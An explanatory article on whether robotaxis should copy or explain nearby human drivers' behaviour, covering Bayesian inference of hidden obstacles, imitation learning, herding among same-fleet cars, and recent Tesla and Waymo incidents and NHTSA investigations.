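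The software then merges the maps from all the drivers. Itkina and colleagues tested it on recorded traffic at a real intersection without traffic lights. In one scene, a car waiting to turn left blocked the view of oncoming traffic. While the car waited, the software inferred that a vehicle was coming. When the car began to turn, the software inferred a gap, which would also have helped the car behind to go.

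In the test, the software classified 72 percent of the hidden squares correctly, compared with 68 percent for a version of Afolabi and colleagues' method. But it got only 66 percent of the occupied squares right, against 83 percent for the older method, which predicted that squares were occupied more often. For a car about to pull out, missing a hidden vehicle is much worse than waiting for one that isn't there, so the higher overall figure doesn't make the newer method safer.

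*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a bolder use of the same reasoning. In one scenario, a car on the main road stops for a long time for no visible reason. The autonomous car infers that a vehicle hidden behind a building is blocking the other car's path, and turns left through the gap. If the driver had instead stopped for a pedestrian, the turn could endanger the pedestrian.

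### Is it better to copy the drivers or to explain them?

Copying other drivers works even when the car has no concept of what they are reacting to. Landolfi and Dragan considered having the car infer the cause, but rejected this because engineers would have to list every possible cause in advance. If everyone moves right for an ambulance and the list contains only obstacles, the software can't identify the ambulance as the cause. Bayes' rule still divides all of the probability among the listed causes, so the software may infer an obstacle that doesn't exist or treat the movement as coincidence.

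Engineers could easily leave a police traffic break, like the one on Interstate 280 in November 2026, off the list of causes. The drivers behind the patrol cars were all holding back, which would have given a cohesive planner a strong reason to hold back too, even if it didn't recognise what the police were doing.

Copying could also help when the car has the wrong friction value for an icy bend, because it can detect that every driver ahead is slowing down. A planner that copied their speed would slow down in time without correcting its friction value. This works only if the other drivers know about the ice and their tyres grip no better than the robotaxi's.

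Explaining drivers' behavior works better than a cohesion penalty when they act alike for some reason other than an obstacle. Three cars taking an exit can move as uniformly as three cars swerving around a van, in which case the penalty is the same. Bayes' rule can distinguish the two cases if the software's map shows the exit. Suppose 30 percent of drivers normally take the exit, and 90 percent would take it if an obstacle blocked the road ahead. With a prior of one in 10,000, three exiting cars raise the probability of an obstacle to only about 0.3 percent, compared with 90 percent for the three swerving cars, so the robotaxi stays on the freeway.

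An explanation also helps the car choose a response. A car that infers there is a pedestrian behind a van can slow down and leave more room, while one that only copies the driver ahead may pass the van just as that driver did. The car can also start to form an explanation from watching a single driver, whereas the cohesion penalty needs at least two.

Engineers could combine the methods by adding "unknown cause" to the list of possible causes. When several drivers behave in a way that nothing else on the list explains, "unknown cause" becomes the most probable entry, and the car could slow down and copy them. The engineers would still have to choose a prior probability for that entry. If they set it too high, the car would copy drivers who only happened to act alike, and if they set it too low, the car would go back to ignoring drivers whose behavior it couldn't explain.

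### Has anyone tested these methods on real roads?

Nobody appears to have published a road test of Landolfi and Dragan's penalty, or a new version of it in 2025 or 2026. Research on inferring hidden objects has continued, but most of it uses recorded traffic, so the software makes predictions without controlling a car.

*Scene Informer* (2023) describes a neural network that predicts whether points in a hidden area are occupied and where any hidden road users will go. When its developers changed the recorded movements of two visible road users, its predictions for the hidden area changed too, so the network had learned to use other people's behaviour. But *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 98 in every 100 points the network marked as occupied were false alarms. This was partly because it marked many points around each hidden vehicle.

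Rothenhäusler and colleagues changed the training so that each hidden road user matches only one predicted point. They tested their network on traffic recorded by Waymo, using a score where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With errors of up to two metres allowed, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, depending on how much of the scene was hidden, while the older network scored 0.18 to 0.27. The improvement is clear, but the scores are still low. Some of the hidden vehicles had been in view a moment earlier, so the network could predict their positions from memory. In one example, both networks missed a hidden car that had not been in view before.

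A planner also needs to know what a hidden road user will do. *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (2023) notes that most methods that use other people's behaviour focus on whether a hidden area is occupied. Predicting hidden road users' paths precisely is still a significant challenge, according to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026). Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave planning to future work.

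Other researchers use vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. These models might reduce the need for a list of causes, since they have learned about many kinds of hazard in training. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) reports that small models trained to name hidden road users did better than larger models without that training. The test used recorded scenes in which detecting the hidden road users would have changed the car's plan the most.

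In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a hazard from an early sign, such as the brake lights of the car ahead. They collected 523 driving scenes and marked when the sign appeared, when the hazard came into view and when a collision or near-collision happened. Their two main models scored 0.81 and 0.83 out of 1 for recommending a suitable action, but only 0.39 and 0.37 for identifying the hazard. Every scene contained a real hazard, so "slow down" was usually good advice, and the test doesn't show how often the models would recommend braking needlessly in ordinary traffic.

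The models are also too slow. In the typical scene, the sign appeared about 2.9 seconds before the collision and the hazard came into view about 1.5 seconds before it. The smaller of the two models took 1.49 seconds to respond, which leaves the car about 1.4 seconds to react, roughly as long as it would have if it waited to detect the hazard directly. The larger model took 2.35 seconds, which leaves about half a second. By contrast, Itkina and colleagues' software ran 56 times a second on an ordinary computer.

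General-purpose models can also detect evidence of danger and still misjudge the risk. In one case in *RiskCueBench* (2026), Google's Gemini identified that the car ahead had braked suddenly, but concluded that there was no risk because the traffic lights were working and no crash was visible.

The nearest thing to a road test used a small research robot. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) describes a robot that infers hidden pedestrians from the movements of visible ones and plans its path accordingly. Its developers trained it in simulation, then transferred the software to a real TurtleBot. The test shows that the inference can guide a physical machine, but a robot at walking pace, unlike a car at road speed, can stop almost at once if it infers wrongly.

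Robotaxi companies may already use similar methods privately. Waymo says its cars draw on other road users' behaviour in winter weather. A company could test either method on public roads by running the software in the background, without control of the car, and recording each place where it would have made the car slow down or swerve because of other drivers. Engineers could then check these records against what the sensors detected a few seconds later, and count how often the drivers had behaved the same way for no reason that mattered to the robotaxi.

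## When does following human drivers make things worse?

When several drivers make the same mistake, a car that follows them can repeat a mistake it might have avoided on its own. In Austin in January 2026, four people drove past a stopped school bus while a Waymo car was still waiting. If the car had copied them, it would have broken the law next to children.

### What if everyone breaks the rule?

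Landolfi and Dragan's planner measures how closely drivers agree, but not whether they are driving safely. Suppose the four cars that passed the bus moved forward by 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 of the largest distance the planner expects in one step. The average is 0.7 and the variance is about 0.0067, so the penalty for standing still is 105 points. The car would stay still only if the driving score deducted well over 100 points for passing the bus.

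When drivers all do the same thing, their behaviour is good evidence of things they can detect at that moment, such as a van in the lane or an ambulance behind them, but much weaker evidence about rare dangers. Someone can speed past a school every morning for ten years without hitting a child, so a line of speeding drivers shows only that none of them expects a child to run out today. Landolfi and Dragan give the example of a city where people always drive at least 20 mph over the limit on the highway. At 20 mph over the limit on a 25 mph street, a car braking firmly would need about 34 metres to stop instead of 10.

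A car that follows traffic could easily speed in a school zone, because these limits often apply for only part of the day and many drivers ignore them. A petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones, and asks for an investigation. The allegation is unproven, and nobody has established that the cars were keeping up with other traffic. NHTSA (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and estimates that the petition covers 1,000 cars. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

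Drivers agree by coincidence far more often than they agree on something unsafe, and copying a coincidence usually does less harm. Suppose one stretch of road in 5,000 has a hazard that the robotaxi misses and other drivers avoid, and on one in 100 the drivers agree by chance, perhaps because they are all going to the same stadium. The robotaxi would copy them uselessly 50 times for every time it helped. If the useful copy prevents a collision with a 1,000-point penalty, following is worthwhile only when the penalty for a useless copy averages less than 20 points. Shifting sideways in an empty street carries a smaller penalty than that, but a wrong freeway exit could easily carry a larger one.

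### When is a second car not a second witness?

In the earlier hidden-obstacle example, one swerving car raised the probability of an obstacle from 1 percent to 31 percent, and a second raised it to 95 percent. That calculation assumed that the two drivers reacted independently. Now suppose that the two cars always act alike, because they run the same software or because the second driver simply follows the first. Once the first has swerved, the second is certain to swerve whether or not there is an obstacle:

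$$P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{both swerve})=\frac{0.01\times 0.9\times 1}{0.01\times 0.9\times 1+0.99\times 0.02\times 1}\approx 0.31$$

The factor of 1 cancels, and the second car adds nothing. Neither would a tenth.

Real drivers are usually somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that the second driver copies the first without checking the road, and suppose that otherwise the driver reacts independently. The second swerve then multiplies the odds by:

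$$\frac{c+(1-c)\times 0.9}{c+(1-c)\times 0.02}$$

| Chance that the second driver copies | Probability of an obstacle after two swerves |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even a little copying does a lot of damage, because drivers rarely swerve needlessly except when following someone who did. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, or herding. For example, one driver dodges a wasp, a second moves over because the first did, and a third moves over after seeing two cars avoid that spot. Each driver is being fairly sensible, even though a single wasp caused all three swerves.

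The cohesion penalty handles this badly because it grows as cars move more alike, and cars that copy each other do move more alike. In the earlier van example, shifts of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave a penalty of 80 points for driving straight on. Three cars copying each other in a tight line might shift by 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. Their variance would be 0.0001 and the penalty would be 8,000 points, even though they provide less evidence than three cars reacting separately.

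Following robotaxis from the same fleet is close to the worst case. On a single day in May 2026, and again in November, several Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. If another Waymo with a cohesion penalty had come up behind them, it would have detected several cars treating the closed lane as open, all running the same faulty software.

Landolfi and Dragan expected human drivers to become scarcer, and suggested that autonomous cars might then follow each other if they couldn't communicate directly. That could work among cars from different companies, but among cars from the same company it lets a single fault spread from one car to the next.

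Following human drivers can also keep a manoeuvre going after the reason for it has gone. Suppose three human drivers go round a van, the van leaves, and the next ten cars are all cohesive robotaxis. The first robotaxi swerves because the human drivers did, and its swerve becomes another example for the second. A single human driver can break the pattern. If one drives straight on after the first three, the average shift falls to 0.6 and the variance rises to about 0.17, which reduces the penalty for driving straight on to less than four points. A street with only robotaxis would have no human driver to do this.

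### What if there is nobody to follow, or only a robotaxi?

A car travelling at 65 mph with sensors that can track traffic 300 metres ahead will have an average of two cars in range if about 700 cars an hour are going its way. Freeway crews often close lanes at night, when there may be far fewer. With one car a minute, the nearest one ahead is more than a mile away.

Robotaxis also encounter each other more often than their share of traffic suggests, because they gather where people request rides. If one car in 20 belonged to a fleet and the fleet were spread randomly, three cars in a row would all belong to it only once in 8,000 times. But Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymo cars for 50 minutes. Stopped cars have no variance, so a cohesive planner would very strongly favor waiting with them.

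A company can easily exclude its own cars because it knows where they are. Other cars are harder to judge. A Tesla looks the same from behind whether a person or FSD is steering, and NHTSA (2025) estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas in the United States have been equipped with FSD. Three Teslas in a row might have independent drivers, or they might all be running the same program.

### Can a car learn from people who aren't there?

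Imitation learning, which trains a network on recorded human driving, offers a way to use human judgement on an empty road. In its simplest form, called behaviour cloning, engineers look for the network weights $w$ with the smallest average error:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\left(\pi_w(o_n),\,a_n\right)$$

Here $o_n$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $n$, $a_n$ is what the human driver did, $\pi_w(o_n)$ is what the network would do, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the two actions. The network may learn from thousands of drivers in thousands of streets, so one driver's reaction to a wasp has very little effect. But it has no access to what the drivers on the road today know. If nobody in the recordings ever met a police traffic break, the network's response to one will be a guess, even though the car could have copied the drivers waiting in the next lane.

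Imitation also has a problem with small errors. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that is half a metre off and needs to get back. If the network drifts that far, it is in a situation it has hardly any training for, and its next decision is likely to be worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. If it recovers at once, it spends $\varepsilon T$ steps in trouble on average. If it never recovers, a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the steps that remain, and the total can approach:

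$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute of driving. If it makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions and recovers immediately, it averages 0.06 bad steps over that minute. If it doesn't recover before the minute ends, it averages 18, or 300 times as many.

A real car would usually recover from some errors, and engineers can train it to recover from more. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), by the Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale, found that plain imitation of 30 million examples was not enough for complex driving. They added artificial examples in which they had pushed the recorded car off its path, and penalised the network for collisions and leaving the road. Engineers can also let the network drive in a simulator and have people label the right action in each situation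 it reaches. This takes a lot of labelling and a simulator that resembles real streets.

### What if the network learns the wrong cue?

A network can match human drivers almost perfectly without learning why they act as they do. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine give an example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). If the recordings include the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the network can learn to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recorded drives, because the light is on whenever the driver is braking. When it drives on its own, it may never brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

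Other cars can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. Suppose engineers have 1,000 recordings of people stopping for school buses, and in 900 of them the car ahead had already stopped. A network that has learned only to stop when the car ahead stops gets 90 percent of them right. It fails in the other 100, where it is the first to arrive and no other car is holding back traffic. Adding more recordings with the same mix doesn't fix this, but adding recordings chosen so that the bus and the stopped cars appear separately might.

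Live following makes the confusion worse if the network has already learned to rely on nearby cars. The car then treats the traffic as confirmation of a judgement that came from the traffic in the first place. As with the two identical cars, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the judgement is right.

### What happened when Tesla copied the rolling stop?

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping. Tesla deliberately programmed a test version of FSD to do the same. The car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and switched the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

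Those conditions made Tesla's version more careful than most people's, but it was still illegal, and it depended on the perception software correctly detecting that nobody was there. A full stop gives the software another second or two to detect anyone it missed. NHTSA evidently didn't accept that a design is acceptable because it copies a common habit, which limits how far any company can go in copying local drivers.

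A network trained on recordings of human drivers can learn not to stop fully at stop signs, even if nobody programs it to do so. Engineers can keep only the recordings of drivers who stopped fully, but if those are one in 20, they lose 95 percent of the examples. The remaining drivers may also have stopped because someone was crossing, so the network could learn to stop for people and ignore the sign.

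### Why is NHTSA investigating Tesla's traffic violations?

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The evaluation started with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the Tesla had entered an intersection on a red light. Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the agency is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to stop these moves.

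Some of the cars that ran red lights apparently stopped completely and then drove off while the light was still red. People seldom do that, so imitation of bad drivers doesn't explain it well, and NHTSA doesn't blame imitation. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so something about its layout may have misled the software. The network may have wrongly learned to start when its neighbours start, which would make it go when cars in the next lane get a green arrow. Misreading the signal would explain the same incidents, and nobody has published the logs that could show which explanation is right.

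By 3 December the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to the information request that NHTSA (2025) sent to Tesla. Among other things, the agency asked for a timeline of each crash showing how the software had classified the signals and lane markings. *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (Jain, 2026) reports that Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to report its findings, then got five more weeks to review more than 8,000 potential violations. The number of real violations could be much smaller. In March, Electrek counted three federal investigations of FSD running at once, including this one. In April, Shepardson and Sriram (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about this inquiry. Those meetings are the latest reported step, and NHTSA had not found a defect at that point.

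### Have newer end-to-end models solved this?

End-to-end models, which go from sensor readings to a path in one network, have improved, partly because they have more recorded driving to learn from. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained models on 500,000 hours of driving. These models took tracked objects as input instead of raw images, but they learned prediction and planning together. The models' errors fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power, and their driving in simulation also improved. But average improvement doesn't guarantee much in a rare scene, because a model can get better at thousands of ordinary junctions and still make the same mistake at a school bus.

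Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) deals with the missing reasons more directly by training a model to write an explanation of each decision as well as a path. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12 percent more accurate than that of a model trained only on paths, and it had fewer close encounters in simulation. But accuracy here means closeness to the path the human driver took, so copying a rolling stop counts as a success. A sensible explanation also doesn't prove that the network chose the path for that reason.

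There is also evidence that a car can learn a lot without copying anyone. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a driving network that Apple researchers trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with copies of the network driving among each other. Although its training included no recorded human driving, it beat earlier methods on tests with recorded human traffic, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The simulator gave the network the positions of other road users, so these results don't show whether a car would fail to detect a van. They do suggest that engineers need human examples more for teaching customs that no simulator contains, such as holding back behind a row of weaving patrol cars, than for teaching a car to avoid collisions.

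### Would following people have helped in the known failures?

Real incidents are a better test than invented ones. The last column below is an inference from the published accounts, not a finding by any investigator. "Not shown" means the accounts don't describe what nearby human drivers did.

| Incident | What nearby people did | Did they give a usable cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Police traffic break, I-280, November 2026 | Waited behind the patrol cars | Yes |
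| Freeway closures, Phoenix, April 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Freeway closures, Bay Area, May and November 2026 | Not shown, but several Waymo cars drove in | Not shown, and the Waymo cars gave a false one |
| School bus, Atlanta, September 2025 | Not shown | Not shown |
| School bus, Austin, January 2026 | Four drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car waited | No, they gave a false one |
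| Flooded road, San Antonio, April 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Flooded underpass, Atlanta, May 2026 | Got through shallower water on the left | Yes |
| Flooded street, San Francisco, November 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dark traffic lights, San Francisco, December 2025 | Kept driving, sometimes round stopped Waymo cars | Partly |

The traffic break is the strongest case for following, because all the other cars had stopped. Potter reports that the Waymo came up to the stopped line and looked for a way round it. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), the video shows the car speeding past the stopped traffic, at one point with its turn signal on. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that it also went briefly onto the hard shoulder.

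The formula might not have helped at the freeway closures, even with plenty of human drivers nearby. People leave a closing lane at different points over several hundred metres, so their sideways movements at any one spot vary a lot. Further on, everyone is in the open lanes and driving straight ahead, which matches what a car in the closed lane is doing.

The useful cue there is the empty lane. If an open lane normally carries 900 cars an hour, arriving at random, the chance that none passes in 20 seconds is about 0.7 percent, so an empty lane is good evidence of a closure. At 60 cars an hour, the chance is 72 percent, so an empty lane is almost no evidence of one. A car that tries to explain other drivers' behaviour could use this cue, but a car that copies their movements would miss it.

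Drivers who reach a flooded road know what their own cars can do. A pickup may get through water that would float a lower car, so a robotaxi that follows it could be stranded. In Atlanta, the other drivers' choice of lane was useful information, but staying out of the water would have been better.

At the dark lights, a Waymo could have watched human drivers to tell whether a light was really out, the question that overloaded Waymo's remote assistants. Drivers with a green light don't usually stop and take turns. If one in 50 did so by mistake, two drivers doing it independently would be strong evidence that the lights were out. But a cohesive Waymo behind three stalled Waymos would have had just as strong a reason to stall.

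Two clear successes in nine rows don't establish a success rate, because the rows include only incidents that reached the news or a regulator. The accounts of five of them also don't describe what the relevant human drivers did. Companies' recordings probably show this for most of them.

### How far should a car follow?

One way to keep Landolfi and Dragan's idea is to let agreement among nearby drivers make the car slow down or ask for help, but never swerve, speed up or set off. This rule would have suited the traffic break, and it would have kept the car from following the four drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. But it rules out some of the idea's best uses. For example, a car that has failed to detect an ambulance needs to move over, and slowing down in front of the ambulance can make things worse.

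Slowing down only partly solves the problem of an undetected van. A robotaxi that braked from 36 to 15 km/h as soon as it detected the swerves would reach a van 40 metres ahead in about eight seconds instead of four. Its perception software would have more chances to detect the van, and if it never detected the van, the crash would have about a sixth of the energy. But this would also cause a lot of needless braking in front of other traffic.

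Requests for help also take up the assistants' time. In the earlier example, ten assistants could answer 20 requests a minute and normally received ten a minute from 400 cars. If each car sent one extra request every 40 minutes, the total would rise to 20 a minute, leaving no spare capacity for a power cut.

Capping the penalty would stop near-identical cars from overwhelming everything else. Landolfi and Dragan set $\beta$ to 1 for simplicity, which let cohesion dominate the driving score when agreement was strong. With a cap of $C$ points, a robotaxi that has missed the van pulls out whenever the chance of hitting an oncoming car is below:

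$$p=\frac{C-11}{1000}$$

The 11 is the difference between the scores for driving straight on and pulling out. A cap of 20 lets the car accept a collision risk of up to 0.9 percent, close to the 0.7 percent it would accept if it had detected the van. A cap of 50 raises the limit to 3.9 percent, which is far too much for a swerve that may be a coincidence. But with a cap of 20, the car also won't copy any manoeuvre that scores more than 20 points worse than what it would otherwise do, including some that would let an ambulance through. No single cap suits both situations, so engineers would probably need a low cap for crossing into oncoming traffic and a higher one for moving towards the kerb.

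A hard rule, such as stopping for a school bus, is one the car must follow even if every other driver breaks it. It stops the car from copying them, but only if the software recognises that the rule applies. In Austin, the remote assistant wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. After that answer, the software would not have applied a hard rule, and the four drivers who had already passed the bus would have seemed to confirm the mistake. When a car detects a possible school bus, it should therefore disregard what other drivers do until it has better evidence of its own.

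Hard rules also take away some of the benefit of copying other drivers. A car that can never exceed the speed limit can't keep up with traffic that does. If it can never run a red light, it will block an intersection where a police officer is waving everyone through, unless its software can recognize the officer's signals. Each rule needs exceptions, and engineers have to think of them in advance, which is work that copying was supposed to avoid.
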